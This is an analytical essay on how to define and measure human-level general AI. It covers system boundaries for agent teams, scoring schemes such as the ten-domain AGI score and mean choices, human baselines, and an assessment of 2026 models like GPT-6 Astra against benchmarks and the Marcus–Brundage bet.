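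The financial example doesn't establish that a group is necessary. Its agents differ mainly in their tools, so a single model with search, a document reader and a code interpreter might do the whole job. ARC-AGI-3 provides a rough test of this. Arcgentica, a harness from the company Symbolica AI, has one agent that coordinates four others, which explore the game, form theories, test them and solve levels. With Claude Opus 4.6, this team scored 39.0% on the public games. PRO-LONG, which uses a single agent with a complete memory, scored 42.4% with the same model. The difference is too small to show that teams are worse, but dividing the work gave no visible advantage. Arcgentica's agents all used the same model, so a team of agents with different abilities might do better.

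Recognising a patchwork AGI would be difficult because nobody launches it as a product. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across enough kinds of task to count as general. This test is stricter than adding up the members' separate abilities. SATzilla would fail it because it gives each problem to a single solver. The interleaved system that planned a walk from a photograph of mushrooms in the earlier example would meet the first condition on that task, but it would be far from general.

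### When a group counts as one system

Four properties seem relevant to whether an assembly is one system: a memory shared by its parts, learning in one part that improves the others, a single controller, and the ability to handle tasks that nobody prepared it for. The table applies these criteria to a model with tools, a team of agents, and all the models that one company has built.

| Criterion | Model with tools | Team of agents | A company's models |
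|---|---|---|---|
| Shared memory | Yes, during a task | Only if they keep a common record | Usually not |
| Transfer between parts | Yes, test results change the model's next attempt | Yes, if agents use each other's findings | Mostly when staff train one model using another |
| One controller | The model | Often, but not in a market | Staff and customers choose the model |
| Unforeseen tasks | The model can write new tools | Depends on how well the team can reorganise itself | People decide what to do |

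Having a single controller is the least useful of these criteria. In Minsky's society of mind, no one agent understands the whole, and nobody would call a person less intelligent if the brain turned out to work that way. A controller can also be as simple as a program that sends photographs to one model and text to another, which doesn't make the models learn from each other.

Shared memory makes it possible for agents to learn from each other, but it doesn't make them one intelligence by itself, because two agents could write to the same file and never read each other's entries. Researchers could test directly whether agents share learning as well as storage by letting one agent learn something, then measuring whether another does better with the shared record than without it.

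If general intelligence is defined by breadth, the ability to handle unforeseen tasks matters most. An examiner could accept any assembly as one system if its developers submit it as a unit, give it a single point of entry, and let it complete the test without anyone switching models or rearranging tools. This rule would count Astra with its memory adapter as one system, as well as a team of agents that divides up new tasks itself. It would also count a patchwork without a controller, provided that a task submitted at one point could reach the right agents.

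The rule puts few limits on what the system can contain, so the examiner should report the tools, the computing cost and any preparation for the test. The rule also shouldn't let people supply abilities the system lacks. Tomašev and colleagues say a patchwork of AI agents might hire people for narrow jobs, such as physical work, and still be AGI in a weaker sense, as long as the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work.

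A company's whole range of models usually fails this test. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra generated the proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and check it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) cites this case in warning against crediting Astra with the work of several systems. The two models could count as one system if either could call on the other whenever a task required it. If staff choose which model to use and pass results from one to the other, the staff are part of the system that produced the proposed proof.

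## How is human-level breadth measured?

After deciding what counts as one system, an examiner has to choose the tasks, the people to compare it with, and a way to combine the scores. Researchers disagree about all of these, and the AGI Society concluded in September 2026 that there is no generally accepted test for AGI. Many older proposals rely on one demanding task, such as the coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Newer methods are meant to cover human abilities more systematically, or to measure how efficiently a system learns.

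### Ten domains of human ability

Hendrycks and colleagues base their definition on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, which almost all major IQ tests now follow. The theory draws on over a century of factor analysis, a method that finds which test scores tend to rise and fall together across people and attributes each group of scores to a common ability. The definition adapts ten broad abilities from the theory, each worth 10% of a total "AGI score".

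| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, essays, proofreading | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding rules, planning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information | 2% | 4% |
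| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently, without inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

A third of GPT-5's 30-point lead over the 2023 version of GPT-4 came from handling images and sound, which the older model couldn't do. In August 2026, the definition's official page still listed only these two models, so no newer system had an official score.

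Each domain consists of narrower abilities with their own points. In science, for example, a model earns 1% if it is proficient in one of physics, chemistry and biology, and the full 2% if it is proficient in at least two. It can show proficiency by getting the top mark in Advanced Placement exams, which American students take at the end of secondary school. For many other abilities, the definition includes sample questions, and a grader judges the model's performance. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer this to a fixed dataset because a model can solve a dataset without being able to do the task it represents. However, two graders may give the same model different scores.

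Each domain contributes at most 10% of a model's total score. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a successor that proved famous conjectures would gain nothing there. The cap makes sense for a measure of breadth, but the equal weights are harder to defend, since speed counts as much as reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable.

The scores of zero for storage depend partly on what the grader allows. Hendrycks and colleagues describe very long prompts and search tools as "capability contortions" that hide a missing ability. But one of their sample questions requires recalling an address the user mentioned earlier that day, which a model could do by keeping notes. If the grader treats the model and its notes as one system, the storage score should rise.

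### How the average treats a jagged profile

Suppose a system scores 100% in eight domains and zero in the other two. The arithmetic mean, which adds the scores and divides by ten, is 80%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root, is zero. Whether the system looks nearly general or not general at all therefore depends on the choice of average.

| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
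|---|---|---|---|
| Eight at 100%, two at 0% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Eight at 100%, two at 10% | 82% | 63% | 10% |
| All ten at 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The arithmetic mean suits a collection of separate jobs, because someone else can do the ones the system can't. The geometric mean is better for work that needs every ability at once. An assistant who forgets each conversation overnight would be useless for many long projects, however good their other nine abilities were.

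Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean but warn that it can mislead, since a system that scored 90% with no long-term storage would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028. Even a model that scored 95% could have only half the points for storage.

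Counting the tasks a system passes can also hide complete failures. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, proposed ten very different tasks and would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. A system could meet that standard even if it failed the other two completely.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes scoring a system with a family of means that differ in their exponent, *p*. A lower *p* penalises weak domains more heavily. The exponent is 1 for the arithmetic mean, 0 for the geometric mean, and −1 for the harmonic mean. The final score is the average over every *p* from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from an earlier total of 58% to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

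Using a geometric mean rewards developers for fixing a model's worst weakness. If GPT-5's storage score rose from 0% to 30%, its arithmetic mean would rise by only 3 points, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% even though one of its scores was zero, because Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of full marks. Replacing them with 1% instead would raise the geometric mean to about 39% and the overall score from 24% to about 36%. No test of memory is precise enough to distinguish one millionth from 1%, so much of the result depends on an arbitrary choice.

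The average also depends on how the definition divides domains. If it had treated storage and retrieval as one memory domain, GPT-5 would have scored 20% for memory, and its geometric mean would have been about 54% instead of zero. Fourati also argues that 24% is realistic because GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles. This is weak support because the two percentages measure different things. A strict average is useful as a warning, but the profile of domain scores is more informative than any of these totals.

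### DeepMind's levels and cognitive profile

"Levels of AGI", a 2023 Google DeepMind paper, classes AI systems as narrow or general and rates their performance separately. An emerging system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A competent one matches at least the median skilled adult, an expert one the 90th percentile, and a virtuoso one the 99th. A superhuman system outperforms everyone. The paper classed AlphaFold as a superhuman narrow system and the chatbots of 2023 as emerging general systems.

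This prevents people from mistaking great skill for breadth, but it doesn't provide a test of breadth. A general system must reach its level on most of a wide range of cognitive tasks, and the levels don't specify which tasks or how many.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), also from DeepMind, starts to fill this gap. It divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. The last two combine the others. An examiner tests the system on unpublished tasks for each faculty, gives the same tasks to a representative sample of people, and plots where the system falls in the distribution of human scores.

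A system's score can mean different things depending on how well people do on the same task. A score of 70% on a memory task is below average if the median person gets 85%, but exceptional if only one person in a hundred gets above 65%.

Unlike the ten domains in the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, DeepMind's faculties include separate categories for attention and metacognition but not for mathematics or speed. A system could therefore look more general under one scheme than under the other. DeepMind's framework was more a plan than a finished test when Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced it in March, since they launched a public hackathon to build the evaluations.

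### Chollet's measure of learning

Chollet's measure concerns how efficiently a system gains a skill, whatever level it eventually reaches. In words, the contribution of each task is:

value of the skill × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The full score averages this over a range of tasks. The difficulty of generalising is the part of the solution that the training examples don't supply. Prior knowledge is how much of the solution the system had at the start, and experience is how much relevant information it received while learning.

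Suppose two systems become equally good at a new game with a value of 1 and a difficulty of 0.6. Both have prior knowledge of 0.1, but one needs experience of 0.2 and the other needs 1.1. The first scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2), or 2, and the second scores 0.6/(0.1 + 1.1), or 0.5. "Human-level" here would mean learning as efficiently as people do across a human range of tasks, after allowing for what the system and people already knew.

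The exact formula uses Kolmogorov complexity, so no program can calculate it in general. ARC-AGI-3 uses a rough substitute, the number of actions a player needs, which measures experience but not prior knowledge. For a model trained on much of the web, prior knowledge is harder to estimate than experience. A designer can keep words and cultural references out of a game, but can't be sure that the model has never read about a similar game.

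### Which people to compare with

The choice of human baseline matters most for skills that few people have. The median person in the world can't translate Portuguese into Japanese, so any program that gets a few sentences right would beat that baseline, though it could still be far worse than a professional translator. The gap between the median person and the best is much smaller for recognising a friend's face. DeepMind's levels therefore compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill.

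A baseline that takes the median separately for each ability also sets a higher standard than a typical person meets, because few people reach the median in everything. If ten abilities were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Abilities are correlated, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, only one person in eleven would be.

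The "well-educated adult" in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is an even more demanding standard. The top mark in an Advanced Placement exam often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or higher of test-takers. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, not simply someone with a degree. Many graduates would presumably fall short in calculus or musical judgement. To judge whether 57% is "halfway to a human", we would need to know what real graduates score on the whole set of tests.

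The strictest standard would compare the system with the best expert in each field, such as the best physicist for physics and the best lawyer for law. No person could meet it, so it is a standard for superhuman breadth. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly reject it. It may still be the right comparison for a company deciding whether AI could replace its entire staff, because a company hires specialists.

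### When the test material leaks

A reasoning test measures memory instead if its questions are in the model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a certain kind of problem, and 30 of the 100 questions in a test are in its training data. It gets all 30 of those right and 60% of the other 70, so it scores 72%.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording the questions or using similar new ones. If the model then scores much lower, the examiner has found that the original questions leaked into its training data. But this won't reveal whether a developer trained the model on thousands of other problems of the same type. Such training may give the model a real skill, but it makes the score weak evidence of the model's other skills. DeepMind's unpublished tasks help more, as long as the examiner keeps replacing them and doesn't publish the task types in advance.

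### Human tests applied to machines

A test that measures one ability in people may measure another in a machine. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known intelligence test, people work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models in 2025 scored worse than most people when given the problems as pictures. When the same problems were described in text, the models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. The picture version was evidently testing the models' ability to interpret images as well as their reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott also describe an experiment in which enlarging some visual puzzles made models do much worse, though the logic was unchanged.

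A machine can match a human score without thinking like a human. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) call the assumption that it must think like one the "ascription fallacy". They mainly criticise Centaur, a language model trained on over ten million human decisions from 160 psychology experiments, which its developers proposed as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Da Pelo and colleagues took one of these experiments and gave other language models information about the task instead of training them on people's choices. In some comparisons, these models predicted the choices about as well as Centaur. Predicting human behaviour is therefore poor evidence that a model works the way people do.

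A definition of AGI based on breadth doesn't require a machine to think like a person, so this criticism doesn't invalidate a score on the tested tasks. It matters when somebody uses the score to predict performance on other tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems' abilities are correlated, as people's are, and tend to rise with the computing power used in pretraining. But a single system's abilities can still be uneven, and GPT-5 could get full marks in mathematics and none for memory storage. An examiner should therefore test each ability directly rather than infer it from a few well-chosen tests.

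### Generality relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that calling a system general means nothing until we specify the tasks, how often each one comes up, how to measure success, and what resources the system may use. Suppose a system succeeds at 95% of desk tasks and 40% of manual tasks. If nine in ten tasks are desk tasks, its average success rate is 89.5%. If half are, it is 67.5%. With a pass mark of 80%, the system counts as general only in the first case.

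Generality is relative to a set of tasks, which is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem. AGI is still a meaningful idea because "human-level breadth" specifies those tasks, at least roughly, as the ones people do.

Majumdar objects that "human-level" can't provide a fixed reference, because people vary so much and there is no agreed list of tasks. He adds that people aren't general in any formal sense, and LeCun makes a similar point, but both points matter only for universal intelligence. The variation among people is a reason to describe the sample precisely, as DeepMind proposes. The lack of an agreed task list is a more serious problem, because a system could reach human level on one reasonable list but not on another.

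Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can stop a system from qualifying as AGI. The seriousness of this problem depends on what "small" means. If 1% of the tasks are replaced, the average success rate can fall by at most one percentage point, so only a system within one point of the pass mark could fail. If every task is altered slightly, the fall could be large, as it was when somebody enlarged the visual puzzles. Examiners should test for this second kind of fragility with changes that people would hardly notice.

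Another result is that no program can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent is AGI. This rules out a perfect automatic test, including one that an AI runs on itself, but examiners don't need certainty. If a system passes 300 randomly chosen tasks, we can be about 95% confident that it fails fewer than 1% of such tasks, because a system that failed 1% would have only about a 5% chance (0.99<sup>300</sup>) of passing all 300. But this calculation requires a random sample, and nobody knows how to draw one from all the tasks that people might face.

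### Testing the combination claim

None of these methods can show that combining learning strategies produced a system's breadth, because they test only the finished system. *Gubernaut* (2026), a paper about an add-on controller for AI agents, similarly argues that a cognitive profile from DeepMind's framework shows how capable the whole agent is, whereas one component's contribution can be measured by switching it on and off.

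To test the combination claim, researchers would first need unfamiliar tasks that look unrelated, such as diagnosing a pump from its sound, learning an invented grammar and working out the rules of a card game. People who don't know how the system works should write the tasks after its developers have stopped changing it. Some tasks should share a hidden procedure, while others share nothing the task writers can identify. If the system transfers what it learns, practice on one task should improve its performance on others in the first group but not in the second.

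The researchers would then remove one strategy at a time and give every version the same tasks. Comparing results task by task makes small effects much easier to detect. Suppose the full system solves 120 of 200 tasks and a version without trial-and-error learning solves 104. From the totals alone, a gap that large could easily be chance. But if the full system solved 20 tasks that the reduced version failed, and the reduced version solved only 4 that the full system failed, chance would produce such a lopsided split less than once in 500 trials.

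Researchers should also retrain each version without the missing strategy, because a strategy may matter mainly during training, as search did for MuZero in Atari games.

Removing learning strategies one at a time can miss their importance if two of them do the same job. A system might score 70% with all its strategies, 69% without imitation, 69% without trial and error, and 40% without either. The first three results suggest that neither strategy matters, and only the fourth shows that the system needs at least one of them.

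The most important comparison is between the combined system and a system that uses one strategy but has the same data, computing power and tools. If their resources differed, the combined system might do better only because it had more. If the single-strategy system matched people on as many of the unseen tasks as the combined system did, combining strategies would not be necessary for breadth, at least on those tasks.

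## How close are the strongest systems to human-level breadth?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within days, two of the industry's best-known executives said that AGI had arrived, or probably had. The results published at the time weren't enough to settle the question, but more informative tests followed in November. The best models now outdo nearly everyone at many problems with checkable answers. They match professionals on a large minority of freelance projects but still fall short of a good employee on open-ended work.

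### The claims of September 2026

At Astra's launch, OpenAI president Greg Brockman told reporters that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, adding, "I think it might be about this model". According to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he emphasized Astra's ability to operate a computer, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets, often faster than a person.

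Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counts this as Huang's third such announcement. In March, Huang had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but his September post didn't mention that standard. A technology analyst told Roytburg that Astra's ability to meet it was still hypothetical. Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He did, because OpenAI had trained Astra on about 100,000 Nvidia chips, but the incentive doesn't show that his claim is false.

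The larger problem is that neither man specified a definition or a test, as the AGI Society pointed out a week after the launch. This is surprising in Brockman's case, because in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* he praises Alan Turing for replacing the vague question of whether a machine is intelligent with a test that somebody could run. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Some computer scientists agree, and Fortune (2026) reported in March that they suspect companies like the term because its vagueness makes it easy to claim progress.

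Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that, on the public evidence, she doesn't believe Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition or measure is stable enough to judge it by. But a term can be useful without a precise definition. Some people are clearly tall, even though "tall" has no exact boundary. A vague term does leave borderline cases undecided, and Astra may be one.

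### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. The oldest is Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine must create something its designers can't account for. Other tests include the coffee test, one in which a robot studies as a student, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which machines must do ordinary jobs. An "anytime" intelligence test uses interactive environments that suit agents of very different speeds and abilities.

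The AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test. Astra had direct results in reasoning, computer use, programming, science and professional work, but nobody had directly evaluated it on some other proposed components of general intelligence. The coffee test and the robot student test require a body, which Astra doesn't have.

Results were also missing for some tests closely tied to current definitions of AGI. EconoTimes (2026) noted in late October that OpenAI had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional tasks. GDPval is the most obvious test of the standard in OpenAI's charter, which is outperforming people at most economically valuable work. As of August, no model newer than GPT-5 had an official result on the "AGI score" proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues.

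Astra had the most striking result, scoring 99.9% with a memory adapter on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games. But the organisation that runs the test said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that the games measure only fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation. He was confident that Astra would fail at some trivial thing an eight-year-old can do. He is probably right, but one such failure would rule Astra out as AGI only if the definition requires a machine to match people at everything.

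On a broader measure, however, Astra scored no higher than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave both models 61 on its Intelligence Index, five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By this measure, the case for calling Astra an AGI is only as strong as it was for Sol two months earlier, and weaker than the case for Fable 5.1.

### Problems with checkable answers

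The scores in this table come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model. The last column gives the best result the announcement lists for any of Anthropic's Claude models.

| Test | Subject | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
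| Agents' Last Exam | Using a computer | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Programming | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Academic questions | 57.2% | – | 65.0% |
| AutomationBench | Office processes | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |

In mathematics, the models have moved from exams to research. For over a decade, the best proven result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this bound to 240, and Astra then helped lower it to 186. General models proved several famous conjectures later in the year. Only a handful of people could have produced any of these results, so the models have passed human level in mathematics by any ordinary standard.

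Computer use is harder to judge. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, but the benchmark gives partial credit, so that isn't the share of tasks it finished. Astra, the newer model, scored higher than Sol and was faster, averaging about 40 minutes per task compared with about 75 for Sol. However, the table has no human scores. Astra would be close to human level if office workers averaged 75% on the same tasks, but far below it if they averaged 98%.

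Long office processes remain difficult, although Astra more than doubled Sol's score on AutomationBench. A small improvement in reliability at each step can produce a gain this large. Suppose a process has 20 steps and any error ruins it. A model that gets each step right 91.8% of the time finishes 18% of these processes, and one that does so 95.7% of the time finishes 41%. Finishing 90% would require getting each step right about 99.5% of the time. Scores could therefore keep rising quickly, but a model that is very good at every step can still be unreliable at the whole job.

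### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index*, published by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, introduced a benchmark of the same name that comes closer to measuring economic value. The benchmark gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and measures the share of projects on which the agent's work is judged at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

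This is the best evidence of rapid progress on whole pieces of work, because the agent has to produce something a client could use. It also weakens the September claims, because GPT-6 Astra, the model Huang called AGI, scored about 21% in Anthropic's table, which means it fell short of the professional on about four projects in five.

An agent can be valuable long before it reaches human level. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a project, the agent costs $20, and checking its work costs $50. With a failure rate of 58.7%, a client who tries the agent first and hires the freelancer when it fails would spend $70 plus 58.7% of $500, or about $364 on average. That is 27% less than hiring the freelancer every time, even though the agent fails more often than it succeeds. Growing sales of AI therefore don't show that it can replace the people whose work it does.

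The index covers only projects that clients can define in advance and freelancers can deliver remotely. Most jobs also involve deciding what needs doing, dealing with colleagues, and remembering what happened last month.

### Open-ended professional work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. It published the results in November 2026 as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Staff graded the output by hand against the standard they expect of employees, and no model met that standard on any task.

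The average grades were much higher than this suggests. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the standard, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. A model whose reports have accurate figures and clear prose but always miss the main finding might get 82% for each one and never produce a report that Epoch would publish. The number of passes is therefore a better guide than the average to whether a model could do the job alone, though the average better reflects how much help it gives.

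On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, didn't improve on their first attempt and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. This may be the most serious weakness, because a model that misjudges its own reports can't improve them the way it can improve proofs, by making many attempts and keeping one that a proof checker accepts.

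Some results were better, with two Claude models reaching the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. The study used a small sample from one unusual employer, whose staff are experts at this kind of analysis, so the standard was well above that of a typical adult. Still, the results show how little can be learned about real work from benchmarks, since Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's own benchmark index.

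### Whether the gap is growing

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that how fast people and organisations change will matter more for AI's effects.

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that AI is improving even where answers are hard to check. He thinks the common argument that it isn't rests on confusing being worse at something with not improving at it, and he puts open-ended tasks only a couple of years behind. His evidence includes a benchmark of over a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety that both experts and models grade. If the trend since 2023 continues, in the first half of 2028 the models will judge these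 arguments as well as the experts do. On a set of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November.

Some of Todd's other evidence is weaker. He reports that about a fifth of books are now more than 25% AI-generated and that these books earn about 10% of revenue. This shows that people buy them, but not that the models write as well as good authors. He also acknowledges that creative writing, conceptual reasoning and taste in choosing research problems may be improving more slowly than average.

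The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because performance on open-ended tasks can rise quickly while performance on checkable ones rises even faster. It is hard to compare the two rates using benchmark scores. A model that already scores 97.6% in mathematics can gain at most 2.4 points, even if it goes from solving exam problems to proving famous conjectures. The gap between the mathematics and freelance work scores has therefore narrowed because the mathematics score is near its maximum. But the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on freelance projects is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress is confined to tasks with checkable answers.

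### Physical work

Physical tasks remain the weakest area. The model in *VLMs are Native Action Models* transferred well from one robot arm to another but still failed more than a third of the time on both, which would be unacceptable for a kitchen worker. Other robots are far more dependable at a single job. For example, the AGI Society lists Waymo's comparisons of crash rates between its driverless cars and human drivers, but these cars are still narrow AI because they only drive.

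These robots are also separate systems from the models that prove theorems. Nobody has shown a single system that combines Fable 5.2's success at freelance projects with even this modest level of manual skill. That is strong evidence against any claim that AGI has arrived if the definition includes plumbing and cooking, but it is irrelevant if the definition covers only cognitive tasks.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

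Roytburg reports that AI researchers have a stricter test than Huang's, and points to a list of ten tasks drawn up by Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. The two made a bet in December 2024 on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027:

1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
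2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about its plot, characters and motives.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of *New York Times* quality, without obvious fabrications.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
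7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human involvement.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same terms.
10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

If AI succeeds at eight of the ten tasks, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to one of Marcus's choice. A panel of judges will decide. Developers may tailor a system to a task, using roughly $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of work, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't count. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet wouldn't depend on advances in hardware.

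In September 2026, Marcus said that, to his knowledge, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten, according to a quotation gleem posted in the Physics Forums discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*. But he called Astra a genuine advance and felt vindicated that it builds symbolic models of the games it plays.

His count now looks too strict for at least two of the tasks. Several models score close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3, although the task covers "almost any" video game, including fast 3D games unlike the benchmark's coloured grids. Models also regularly convert proofs into a form that software can check. For this task, the bet requires success on all 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, limited to results that build on existing formal libraries. The famous conjectures proved in 2026 are the best evidence for the ninth task, if the judges accept mathematics as scientific discovery.

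Elsewhere, the evidence falls well short. Completing 16% of a set of legal tasks doesn't suggest that a system can do legal work reliably. In a *New York Times* quiz that Todd cites, readers more than half the time preferred AI-generated text to passages by authors such as Cormac McCarthy and Ursula Le Guin, but holding a reader's interest for a few paragraphs is much easier than writing a prize-winning novel. The evidence is still far from establishing success at eight of the ten.

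The list is also better at confirming AGI than at ruling it out. Marcus and Brundage say that four of the ten tasks are within reach of ordinary adults, two require expert ability and four push the limits of the most proficient people. A machine that matched ordinary adults at everything they can do, and experts at law and programming, could score six out of ten and fail. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several tasks look more like superintelligence.

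Forrester, a consultancy, sets a much lower standard. Its first stage of AGI is a system that works effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision". Astra may well meet this definition, but so could many narrow systems, because the definition does not require generality.

### The case that AGI already exists

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made the most prominent academic case that language models already had general intelligence by reasonable standards, in *Nature* in February 2026, seven months before Astra. In their view, general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject or a humanlike way of thinking, because no person is perfect or has mastered everything.

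Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig dated AGI's arrival even earlier. According to Musser, they argued in 2023 that language models qualified as AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Language is a distinct faculty in people, and some who lose it through brain damage can still play chess or do mathematics. Agüera y Arcas thinks language models are different because their linguistic and reasoning abilities aren't cleanly separated, so users can ask them to do an open-ended range of things.

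These arguments rightly reject standards that no person could meet, but a system can attempt any task without doing it as well as people do. The chatbots of 2023 would attempt almost any freelance project, yet even the best agent of October 2025 matched professionals on only one project in forty.

People and models also differ in how they close gaps in their abilities. A new employee who can't use the company's accounting software will usually learn it within weeks and remember it afterwards. A model can make notes, but its underlying abilities normally stay the same until its developer trains it again. If a system can have gaps and still count as generally intelligent, its ability to close them matters at least as much as how many it has.

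Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI, objects to how the models learn. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and would still learn and reason much better. That standard would exclude people, so it is too strict a test of human-level breadth. His complaint about efficiency matters under Chollet's definition, though, which counts prior knowledge against a system. Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, said that it did nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. A system could do nothing beyond Goertzel's abilities and still have human-level intelligence, since a machine that could do everything he can do would be AGI by almost anyone's definition.

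The amount of supervision the models need may be a better guide to what they still lack. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, and would have received full marks on a benchmark that recorded only the result, but Halperin told Roytburg that he "had to sit there babysitting it for three hours".

### What the forecasters mean

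The founders of Google DeepMind describe AGI as still to come. In November 2026, Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. By minimal AGI, he means a system that can do the kinds of cognitive task that people typically can, but need not match the achievements of exceptional people.

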